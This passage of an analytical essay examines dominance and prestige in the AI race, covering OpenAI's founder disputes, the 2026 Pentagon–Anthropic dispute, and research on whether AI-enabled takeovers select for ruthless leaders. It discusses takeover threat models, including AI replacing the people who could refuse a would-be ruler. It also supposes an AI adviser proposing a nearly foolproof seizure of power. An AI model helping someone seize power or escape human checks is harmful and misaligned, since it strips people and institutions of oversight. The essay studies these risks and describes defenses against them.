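We can learn little from these contests about how the winners share. Brockman's stake was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) describes a 2017 journal entry in which Brockman asked what would take him to $1 billion. Altman testified that he gave the young nonprofit $3.75 million and gave early employees shares worth several times that. He says he has no direct stake in OpenAI, though he has an indirect one through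 the startup incubator Y Combinator. Either man could be made to look generous or greedy by choosing among these facts. We also can't compare them with Musk, because we don't know what he would have given away had he won in 2017.

Three contests in one company also cannot establish which route an AI race usually rewards. They involve many of the same people, and the first shaped the other two, so they are closer to one case than to three. Nobody measured fear or respect at the time. People also study OpenAI because its quarrels became public. A company whose staff were too frightened to object might leave no letter, lawsuit or court-released emails to study. None of the contestants had the powers of a state, unlike the US government in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic.

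### Leaving to start a rival

During the 2017 negotiations, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once a company was on track to AGI, the company would matter more than any individual. Later events partly support both views. In 2023, nearly all employees threatened to leave at once, and within days this overturned the board's decision to fire Altman. When Sutskever and Murati left separately in 2024, Altman stayed in charge.

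Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both founded competing laboratories, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Other former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic in 2021. Departures like these can be a form of leveling, and unlike open resistance, they don't require a majority. They deprive a leader of scarce skills, give unhappy colleagues somewhere to go and create a competitor the leader can't control.

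But people also leave for money, to pursue a scientific idea or to be in charge themselves, and only some departures are attempts to check anyone. Leaving also has a drawback as a check, because each new laboratory adds a competitor to the race. Musk testified that he helped to create OpenAI partly so that companies like Google would not control AI alone. He later founded xAI, and agreed under questioning that, as a for-profit company, it carries some safety risk.

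Leaders can make it harder to leave. Unsold shares give employees a reason to stay, and the twelve former employees complained in their 2025 brief that OpenAI had made departing staff sign lifelong agreements not to disparage it. A lawsuit over trade secrets may discourage other engineers from moving even if the company loses, though companies also have real secrets to protect. Musk did not object to such moves when Tesla was recruiting from OpenAI. When he was asked about helping Tesla hire the OpenAI scientist Andrej Karpathy while he himself was on OpenAI's board, he answered that people should be free to work where they want.

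Experts can check a leader by threatening to leave only while the company needs them. Suppose nine in ten researchers leave. If people do all the research, output falls by 90 percent. If AI systems do 80 percent of the research and keep running, output falls by 18 percent, which is nine-tenths of the 20 percent that people did. A leader could probably survive that. This loss of dependence on staff is central to forecasts of AI-enabled takeovers.

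The loss would be larger if the AI systems still needed people to choose the problems, check the results or repair the machines. The same departures could then still stop most of the work, and a few people whom AI could not replace would have more leverage than any single researcher had in 2023. They might also coordinate more easily than 770 employees, although a leader would have fewer people to win over or frighten.

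AI could also make it easier to start a rival, since a small group might do work that once took hundreds of people. But the group would need computing power. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that expanding OpenAI's cluster from 600 to 5,000 specialized chips would cost at most $12 million. By December 2018 Musk was telling the founders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed billions every year. Experts who leave take their knowledge and reputation with them, but not the computers or any AI systems that do the research.

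## The US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, drop its last two limits on military use of its models. Anthropic refused. The government ordered its agencies to stop using the company's products and told defense contractors to stop doing business with it. The people who fought over OpenAI could sue or withdraw money or labor, but a government can also forbid others to deal with a company. The dispute therefore set a firm with skills the military wanted against a state that could impose heavy losses on it.

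The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin sets out emails, memos and meetings that neither side disputes, though her conclusions are more contested.

### Two limits on military use

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The company passed an 18-month vetting process for top secret work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

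These limits existed only in contracts. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The Pentagon wanted permission for uses that Anthropic had no technical way to prevent.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill on its own, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

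Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a category Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude endangered a military that, according to the second, needed it.

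### Penalties and their price

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth announced his own measures about an hour later.

| Measure | Effect | Latest reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
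| Defense Production Act | Would have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without limits | Threatened only |
| Trump's order | All federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Blocked in March and again in August |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Companies that work with the military stop all business with Anthropic, even if unrelated | Blocked in March, struck down in August |
| Risk label under an older procurement law | Excludes Anthropic from national security systems | Blocked in March, struck down in August |
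| Risk label under a 2018 supply-chain law | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | Upheld in September, with a request for rehearing |

Several agencies cut off Claude within hours. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full penalties would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was suing over lost business, but the government offered no evidence against its estimates.

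The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew that spring. Lin gave this little weight, because she had already blocked the widest penalties in March. Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, noted in August that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic went public in November, in the largest initial public offering on record. The penalties did not ruin the company, but nobody knows what they would have done if they had stayed in force.

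### Two courts, two answers

On March 9, Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Lin blocked the measures on March 26. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her saying that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

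In her final ruling, on August 27, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Much of the ruling concerns a four-page memo that Michael wrote to justify the risk label, in which he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later stopped defending that claim and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin found no evidence that it planned to. She also cited an email about the contract talks that Michael sent Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation, in which he wrote, "I think we are very close here."

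In April, however, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second risk label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with military supplies during an active conflict. On September 25 they upheld the label two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. The majority also held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, disagreed that Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

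In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the latest report available in December 2026.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Together, they allow the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems, but not to stop those contractors from using Claude for anything else. Other agencies remain free to buy from Anthropic. The courts therefore greatly reduced Anthropic's losses from refusing, but they did not decide who should set limits on military AI. The rulings had this effect only because the government obeyed them. By August it had complied with Lin's first order for more than five months.

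### The case for elected authority

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funding, but neither has that kind of control over Amodei. A contract for all lawful uses would have left Congress and the courts to set the limits. A company that thinks surveillance law is out of date can ask Congress to change it, like anyone else.

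The limits also raise a practical worry. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. An officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company's permission. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier who can withhold critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

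Anthropic accepted part of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The company held that it could decline to sell a product for a use it considered unsafe, and that the Pentagon could then buy from someone else. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier.

The government's argument gets stronger as an AI race approaches a single winner. When several companies sell similar models, one company's conditions are an inconvenience. If only one company had a model good enough for the job, its conditions would come close to a veto over the military, whatever the company intended. The argument supports refusing Anthropic's terms, and perhaps compelling a sole supplier under an act of Congress. It gives much less support to stopping a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

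### Who gave way

Anthropic made most of its concessions before the deadline, when it gave up all but two of its restrictions to keep the Pentagon's business. It kept those two despite the threats and penalties. The Pentagon did not accept them and ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. It then had to replace a model it had been using in military operations, and it did not get Claude on the terms it wanted.

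Rival suppliers made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and Huamani reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the punishment being announced. The competition also reduced Anthropic's leverage, as Zeng and colleagues use the term, because other companies could supply a model. Even so, some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity.

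So did 149 former judges, a group of former military leaders, several technology trade associations, civil liberties groups and a number of Catholic theologians. The institute says that its own brief was the only one on the government's side in the Washington case. This support is a sign of wide respect among professionals, but it doesn't measure public opinion, and Anthropic lost that case anyway. Anthropic's public statements had a more direct effect, because they helped bring on the penalties and then became the basis of its free-speech claim. Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust, and Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

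The government also continued to want Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed senior officials on it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes "productive and constructive" talks at the White House ten days later. It also cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy the model. These agencies chose to work with a company that the president had called "out-of-control", which makes Anthropic's influence here closer to prestige than to dominance.

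### The order to suspend Fable

On June 12 the government used a different power, export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026) also cites the company as its source for the order.

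The government gave no details of its security concern in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company, an interested party, said the demonstration it reviewed had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other companies' models could also find. It called the order a misunderstanding and did not link it to the Pentagon dispute. It said government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law, and that this order did not meet that standard. Anthropic released a newer version, Fable 5.2, in November.

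Anthropic had held out against the Pentagon for months, but it obeyed this order the same day while objecting to it. In February the government was asking for consent, which the company could withhold, but in June the government only needed the company to stop doing something. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. The order was also a more efficient use of coercion, because a state can shut down a product much more easily than it can make unwilling experts produce one. The comparison isn't perfect, since the government never tested whether it could compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act.

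### The powers of an office

The power to exclude a supplier belongs to the office of defense secretary. Hegseth will lose it when he leaves, and his successor will have it on the first day. Contractors who feared losing military work had a reason to drop Claude, and fear of loss is part of the definition of dominance. But the power of an office differs from personal dominance, just as any schoolteacher can hand out detentions but only some frighten their pupils. The dispute was therefore not simply a case of dominance defeating or failing to defeat prestige.

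People also obey officials for reasons other than fear. They may accept that an official has the right to decide, even when they dislike the decision, and they can appeal to a court that may overrule it. There is no such appeal against someone who dominates others personally. Because an official's power comes with the post, its use reveals little about the person. Even a mild official who hates confrontation could sign an export ban. A coercive act in office also doesn't show that the official rose by intimidating people, since voters and senators may have chosen them for other reasons.

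The distinction is less clear when officials go beyond their legal powers. Lin distinguished "sovereign power" from "contractual power". When the Pentagon stops buying Claude, it withholds a benefit, as any dissatisfied customer can and as Anthropic did when it refused to sell on the Pentagon's terms. But it uses a threat no ordinary customer could make when it tells thousands of other companies to shun Anthropic. Notice & Comment, a legal blog, points out that the Pentagon chose a rarely used law over the ordinary ways of ending a contract.

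Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to order the boycott. If that is right, people who complied were yielding to a threat without legal backing, which is closer to dominance than obeying a valid order would be. The exclusion that the appeals court upheld is, for now, lawful coercion. Hegseth ordered both within a week, so it makes more sense to classify the acts than the person.

### Does the last stage reward coercive power?

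The dispute partly supports the view some people hold that skill and reputation matter early in an AI race but coercive power will decide it at the end. Anthropic had one of the best models in the world, yet the government could remove it from a large market with two social media posts and close two of its products to every customer in an evening. No company has comparable powers over a state. Appeal judges were reluctant to overrule a defense secretary during a military conflict, and they might be even more reluctant in a tense final stage of a race.

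Coercion was less effective at getting what the Pentagon had originally asked for. Anthropic kept its two limits, the courts removed the broadest penalties, and other parts of the government sought its next model. This outcome depended on conditions that might not hold at a later stage. Anthropic had enough private customers to survive the loss of government work, officials obeyed judges they disagreed with, and the company's skills were still scarce enough for agencies to want them. A government that ignored its courts, or that already had AI able to build the next model, could have pressed much harder. If Anthropic had been the only capable supplier, however, the Pentagon could not have turned to OpenAI and might have had to either accept the company's terms or compel it outright.

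Even if coercive power decides the last stage, dominant people will not necessarily win it. The power that mattered in 2026 came with public office, so the advantage goes to whoever holds the office or can persuade the person who does. For the head of an AI company, that could make the respect of officials more valuable than an ability to intimidate rivals. Whether dominant people get those offices depends on how countries choose their leaders, and in the experiments on imagined and real wars, threat only slightly increased voters' preference for dominant leaders.

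## The forecast that seizing power with AI selects for ruthless people

The officials in the dispute over Claude had been elected or appointed to their posts. Someone who seized power with the help of AI would need no such permission. Tom Davidson, who studies this risk at Forethought, a research center in Oxford, thinks a person who did so would probably be worse than average. He made the argument in January 2025, and it also appears in the center's newsletter as Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. The essay compares takeovers by people with takeovers by AI systems acting for themselves, and Davidson leans toward thinking that the human kind would be worse. His reasoning about people describes a selection effect:

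1. People vary enormously in how kind and moral they are.
2. Most of them would not seize power for themselves or a small group, even if they could. (Davidson leaves this step mostly implicit.)
3. Those who would are more likely than other people to have dark triad traits.
4. A takeover is therefore evidence about the character of whoever carried it out.

The dark triad is three traits that tend to occur together. Narcissism is self-importance, a sense of entitlement, and a readiness to exploit people. Machiavellianism is the strategic manipulation of others for one's own ends. Psychopathy is callousness, a lack of guilt, and impulsive, antisocial behavior. Everyone has these traits to some degree. Davidson also worries about sadism and vengefulness, because a ruler with either might hurt people without gaining anything.

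Dark traits such as narcissism overlap with dominance but are not the same thing. A narcissist may crave admiration and be good at winning it, and so could rise through prestige.

### How much a takeover would reveal

The strength of the fourth step depends on how much likelier ruthless people are to seize power than everyone else. Bayes' rule gives the relationship:

odds that the person is ruthless, after a takeover = odds before × (chance that a ruthless person would seize power ÷ chance that anyone else would)

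The table applies the rule to invented numbers. Each percentage is the probability that someone who has seized power is ruthless.

| How many times likelier a ruthless person is to seize power | If 5% of those with the opportunity are ruthless | If 15% are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 14% | 35% |
| 10 | 34% | 64% |
| 30 | 61% | 84% |

Nobody has measured the ratio in the first column for AI-enabled takeovers. If it is 3, most people who seized power would still not be ruthless, but if it is 30, most would be.

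Holding back from seizing power is much weaker evidence about a person's character than seizing it. Suppose 5 percent of the people who could seize power are ruthless, and that 20 percent of ruthless people and 2 percent of others would do so. If someone holds back, the probability that they are ruthless falls only to about 4 percent, because most ruthless people would also hold back.

One of Davidson's two reasons to be careful with the argument is that people often behave badly as a means to something else. A ruler with unchallenged power and enormous wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone and might behave better than they did while rising to power.

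The other is that a takeover may be stronger evidence about a person's respect for rules than about their goals. Davidson says that whether someone seizes power depends more on their commitment to cooperation, property rights, law and freedom than on what they want in the long run. He therefore thinks it is not quite right to picture a scale from good values to bad ones, with a line beyond which people seize power. A person who wants to cure every disease but sees laws as obstacles might seize power, while a selfish person who respects the law might not. The first person might also share a great deal afterwards, though on terms that nobody else could change.

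In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) list several possible motives for seizing power, including personal glory, ideology, and the belief that doing nothing will lead to catastrophe. They make no claim about how many people would try.

In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Davidson described a path to a takeover that further weakens the claim that seizing power selects for ruthless people. He thinks a takeover is more likely to begin with someone already powerful who keeps trying to double their power, each time for reasons that seem good, than with someone plotting to overthrow the government. Very late in the process, this person concludes that the government is doing terrible damage, and an AI adviser mentions a nearly foolproof plan to take over. Davidson and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared this to Volkswagen, where a team built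 software that made cars run cleanly during emissions tests and pollute more on the road. Wiblin, who did not know the details, guessed that the company had got there step by step.

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, thinks well-meaning people could take the last step too. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026), his debate with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it, he expects that good people would overcome their moral objections to a takeover if a reliable AI told them that the alternative was probably disaster.

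All this lowers the ratio in the table. Davidson also told 80,000 Hours that people rarely think about seizing power today partly because they would have no chance of succeeding. If AI gives them a chance, it will tempt people who never consider it now. The easier AI makes a takeover, the less unusual a person has to be to attempt one, so one half of the forecast weakens the other. Selection for ruthlessness would stay strong only if the final steps remained so plainly illegal or cruel that most people refused to take them.

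### Soldiers, officials and staff

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use military force, officials to govern, and workers to run the economy that pays for both. Each of these groups can refuse to cooperate, so a ruler has to keep enough of them willing. More than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the 20th century, few of them in mature democracies, and their leaders generally had to get other people to cooperate.

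Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this dependence. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, administrators and researchers, and all obeyed one person, nobody would be left in a position to refuse. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose their force because the work would go on anyway. That person could eventually replace even the allies who had helped with the takeover.

The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields. For this AI to replace soldiers and officials, armies and governments would also have to use it, and they could refuse or set strict rules. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson pointed out that hundreds of people were involved in developing a model like GPT-5. Anyone who tried to make such a model serve a faction would risk a colleague noticing and reporting it, but that risk falls if AI takes over the research.

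Davidson and colleagues recommend ways to keep more people involved. Developers can forbid their systems to help with coups, let outsiders audit them, and give several independent groups access to the most capable models. Governments can buy military AI from more than one supplier. Davidson thinks a takeover probably won't happen, mainly because power is still widely spread and nearly everyone has a reason to keep it that way. But he was not confident that the chance of a tiny group seizing control of the United States was below 1 percent.

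### What happens to prestige

In the "Big Man" model, the leader no longer benefited from being generous once the followers' contributions were worth too little to him. A ruler whose AI systems do all the work is in the same position and has no practical need to earn anyone's respect.

Fear also loses some of its use, since a ruler has no reason to frighten people into working when nobody needs their work. But a ruler would still want to stop people from interfering. Davidson imagines someone who never orders an attack and just lets opponents know who controls the automated army, which would still be dominance. AI may therefore reduce the need for prestige more than the need for dominance.

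A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, applies this reasoning to history in response to the copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* posted there. The commenter says most conquerors had practical reasons to get along with at least some people. Hitler protected his inner circle while committing genocide, probably because he still needed cooperation to stay in power. If that is right, past rulers' decent treatment of their supporters is weak evidence of how a ruler who needed no supporters would behave.

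Another reader objects that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want concerns other people. Whether they want love or want everyone to cower, simulations would probably not satisfy them. The first reader expects AI companions to be good enough, or better.

The prestige motive, the desire for admiration, might make rulers generous even when they need nothing material in return. Rulers can order praise from people or machines, but if they want people to mean it, they have to give them some reason to. Rulers who no longer depend on other people therefore lose one motive for sharing but keep others. The strength of those other motives depends on the person, so it matters whom a takeover selects.

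Most leaders would stop needing other people gradually. Until AI could replace the last engineers or officers, a leader would still need their cooperation, and earning their respect would be one way to keep it. Prestige could therefore be most valuable to a would-be ruler just before AI made it unnecessary.

### Winning the race and seizing power

Building the best AI system and seizing power with it are different achievements:

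| | Building the best system | Seizing power with it |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Attract talent, money and computing power for years | Take control that the law and other people would deny |
| Who can refuse | Researchers, investors, customers, governments | Fewer people, as AI replaces them |
| Helpful qualities | Skill, good judgment, a reputation for keeping promises, hard bargaining | Disregard for rules, secrecy, a taste for risk |

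The person who wins the AI race may not be the one who uses AI to seize power. Davidson and colleagues name heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. A respected scientist could build the best AI system in the world and then lose control of it to a minister, a general or a deputy. The race would then have rewarded prestige, even though the takeover rewarded something else.

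The winner of an AI race may also choose not to seize power. A company could have the best system, sell it to customers and obey the courts, and its leader would then be very rich and influential but not a ruler. Davidson's argument assumes that a takeover has happened, so it does not imply that a takeover is likely or that ruthless people are likely to win the race.

The pool of candidates is also very small, because only a handful of companies can afford to build the most advanced systems. If the race has put three people in a position to seize power and none of them is willing, no takeover happens, however many ruthless people there are elsewhere. The likelihood of a takeover therefore depends heavily on whom the race promotes, even if the race itself never rewards ruthlessness.

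In the debate with Herd, cousin_it offers a selection argument that does not depend on personality traits. Suppose several rulers with powerful AI compete. Spending on ordinary people leaves a ruler with less for the competition, so the rulers who care least about ordinary people will tend to win. This would be a selection effect on generosity itself. It could also be a position effect, because a kind ruler might cut back on generosity to survive. The argument holds only if the rivalry is long and small savings decide the outcome. Herd expects intense competition to be fairly brief, and thinks even 1 percent of a rapidly growing economy would leave people better off than ever before.

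### Dark traits among powerful people

Nobody has seized a country with AI, so the closest evidence comes from people who hold ordinary kinds of power. Three researchers worried about who will control advanced AI have reviewed it. They call their review a starting point and warn that they have not carefully vetted every study.

| Group | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11,497 adults in 16 samples | Psychopathy, by any test | 4.5% (95% interval: 1.6% to 7.9%) |
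| General adult population | Psychopathy, by a strict checklist that emphasizes crime | 1.2% (0% to 3.7%) |
| Certain professional groups, including managers and executives | Psychopathy | 12.9% |
| 43,093 US adults | Narcissistic personality disorder | 6.2%, or 1.0% under stricter rules |
| Candidates for German state parliaments | General dark-trait score, from 1 to 5 | 0.5 to 0.7 points above German students |

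The figure for professional groups is almost three times the figure for the general population. If promotion alone caused the difference, it would correspond to a ratio of about 3 in the earlier table on takeovers. The difference is noticeable, but 87 percent of the people in these groups fell below the threshold. The groups also included professionals who were not managers, so the figure is only a rough guide to people with power.

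The percentages depend heavily on the threshold researchers set for a diagnosis. The two figures for narcissistic personality disorder come from the same people, but researchers required at least one symptom to cause problems in the person's life for the higher figure, and every symptom that counts toward the diagnosis to cause distress or impairment for the lower one. Neither rule is ideal for a study of rulers, because a narcissist who feels fine and functions well may rise the furthest.

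Most of the data also come from questionnaires people fill in about themselves. The reviewers think this makes the traits look rarer than they are, because people hide them or don't notice them. Still, in a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries, almost 17 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, although agreeing with one dramatic sentence is very different from wanting to rule over others.

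The German result is about candidates, many of whom presumably lost. It suggests that people with darker traits are more likely to run for office, but it is weaker evidence about whether voters choose them.

The reviewers describe plausible ways in which dark traits help people rise. Narcissists want high positions and often make a charming first impression. Machiavellian people plan ahead, and callous people consider options that others would rule out. But the impulsive side of psychopathy is associated with prison and homelessness, which make it harder to reach the top of a large organization. The person most likely to rise would be callous and patient, a combination rarer than psychopathy in general because callousness and impulsiveness tend to go together.

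None of these comparisons shows whether people had the traits before they gained power. The best test of that in ordinary careers is still the 14-year study by Anderson and colleagues, in which disagreeable people were no more likely than others to gain power. Disagreeableness overlaps with much of the dark triad, though the two are not identical. Overall, there is little evidence that ordinary careers strongly select for these traits.

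The reviewers' findings may not apply to violent seizures of power. Almost all their data come from Western democracies, and they note that some environments may select so strongly for malevolence that it hardly matters how common the traits are in the population. They believe several historical dictators had strong dark traits, though they base this on biography rather than tests.

### Dominance, power and cheating

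Psychologists have studied more directly whether dishonesty among the powerful comes from the kind of people who gain power or from power itself. In five studies with 1,366 participants, they measured dominance and prestige with questionnaires about how people saw themselves, so the prestige score reflects how respected people felt, which may differ from how respected they were. The table shows how strongly dominance and prestige each correlated with dishonesty or a related measure.

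| Participants | Measure | Dominance | Prestige | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 students | Reported the total of two private die throws, which set their number of raffle tickets | 0.26 | 0.13 | Not measured |
| 179 workers in Europe | Claimed at least 14 from five virtual die throws that always totaled 12 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 141 students | Accepted excuses for wrongdoing | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.15 |
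| 178 workers in Britain | Claimed to have solved impossible puzzles for a bonus | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 664 residents of a European city | Broke Covid-19 rules or planned to | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 (500 employed people) |

The correlation with dominance was statistically significant every time, and the correlation with prestige never was. The measures differ in quality. Nobody else could see the students' dice, so the researchers could not tell which students cheated, but more dominant students reported higher throws, and dominance does not affect how dice land. The virtual dice were a better measure because anyone who claimed 14 had lied, and 35 percent of participants claimed it. The study of excuses measured only attitudes, because the researchers had found in a trial run that too few students would lie about the puzzles.

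In the two studies that measured power at work, the second and the fifth, people with power were more dishonest. They also scored higher on dominance, by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and on prestige, by a similar or slightly smaller amount. When the researchers controlled for dominance and prestige, power no longer had a statistically significant effect on dishonesty. They concluded that dishonesty at the top may come from dominant people being overrepresented there, not from power itself.

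The results don't fully support that conclusion. In the study with virtual dice, the estimated effect of power fell from 0.36 to 0.30, and its p-value rose from 0.029 to 0.082. In the Covid-19 study, the effect fell from 0.121 to 0.103, and the p-value rose from 0.035 to 0.073. Both p-values rose above the usual threshold of 0.05, but about five-sixths of each effect remained. Differences in dominance and prestige seem to explain only a small part of the link between power and dishonesty in these samples. The rest could come from other kinds of selection, from power itself or from chance.

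These two studies measured dominance and power at the same time, so a promotion might also have made people more dominant. In the third and fourth studies, the researchers addressed this problem by measuring dominance at least a week in advance and then assigning power at random. In the third, students became either managers or assistants, and the managers' evaluations affected the size of the voucher their assistants could win. The managers were, if anything, slightly less willing to excuse wrongdoing. In the fourth, people wrote about a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. Which one they wrote about made no measurable difference to how much they cheated.

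These experiments are good evidence that briefly having minor power doesn't make people dishonest, but they can't show what years of real power would do. The Covid-19 study also gives a hint that the two causes combine. Dominance predicted rule-breaking only among people with authority at work. However, the difference between people with and without authority narrowly missed statistical significance, and it did not appear when the researchers combined four of the studies.

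Ordinary promotion may select slightly for dishonesty by favoring dominant people. If people with power are 0.4 standard deviations more dominant than others, and dominance correlates with dishonesty at 0.2, we would expect them to be 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, standard deviations more dishonest, which hardly anyone would notice. A takeover might select much harder. If only people three standard deviations above average in dominance would attempt one, the same calculation gives 0.6 standard deviations. That difference would be substantial, but the calculation assumes that a relationship found among students and office workers holds at the extreme.

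The studies are about cheating for small gains, which is different from refusing to share, since someone might lie about a die roll and still give generously to a friend. They do bear on Davidson's point about respect for rules, because people who scored higher on dominance were somewhat more willing to break rules when nobody was watching.

### Trusted people and trustworthy people

Herd disputes that viciousness is the usual route to power. In the debate, he agrees that it often helps but adds that power often goes to people "perceived as trustworthy and cooperative", because this wins them broad support. He thinks this applies especially to companies, where people know their leaders better than voters know politicians. His *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) describes the powerful as only "modestly worse than average" in temperament. (ASI is artificial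 superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any person.) He claims more broadly that secure power would improve most rulers.

Much of the evidence on ordinary groups supports him, including the 14-year study of careers and the fact that OpenAI's other founders refused to give Musk control. When people can choose whom to follow and have time to learn what the candidates are like, they reject some of the worst ones.

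Herd does not think that seizing power with AI reliably selects for ruthless people. He accepts that malevolent people are overrepresented in powerful positions and that competition for power favors bad individuals. But he puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10 percent for the people most likely to end up in control of advanced AI, and he stresses how uncertain this is.

The word "perceived" is a weak point in his objection, because people who seem trustworthy win support whether or not they are. According to the review of dark traits, people with these traits tend to conceal them, and others often fail to recognize them. Narcissists make a better impression at first than they do later. Long acquaintance therefore helps people judge who is trustworthy, and the head of an AI company who has kept the same colleagues' trust for ten years has passed a harder test than a stranger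 who impresses a board in an afternoon.

A founder may keep every promise for a decade partly because breaking one would drive away engineers and investors. The founder may sincerely believe that this honesty is a matter of character, but even close colleagues could not tell whether it is, since they have only seen how the founder behaves while needing them. If AI later removes that need, the founder's good record will have come from conditions that no longer exist.

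For the same reason, a race that depends on voluntary support cannot directly favor leaders who would behave well even if they needed no one's support. Such leaders may still differ in small ways from those who are generous only to allies, such as in how they treat someone they could mistreat with little risk, like a former employee, a defeated rival or a supplier with no other customer. A board or government that wanted to know how a leader would use unchecked power could learn more from people like these than from the leader's closest allies.

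## Experiments on who gives money away

In *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives* (2019), Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues used a dictator game, a charity appeal and a survey of people's jobs to test whether the dominance, prestige and leadership motives predict what people do.

The questionnaire has six items for each motive. People with a strong dominance motive agree that they enjoy bending others to their will and would use aggressive tactics to get their way. People with a strong prestige motive want recognition and feel sad when nobody notices their talents. People with a strong leadership motive like directing others and think they do it well.

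The results are about which kind of desire goes with giving. They are only indirect evidence about which route to rank goes with it, because someone with a strong dominance motive may frighten nobody, and someone whom others fear may not enjoy it.

The motives also overlap, because all three include a general wish for power. Among the dictator game players, the correlations between them ranged from 0.37 to 0.40. Suessenbach and colleagues therefore tested each motive both alone and with the other two held constant, and the results sometimes differed.

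### Three pounds and a stranger

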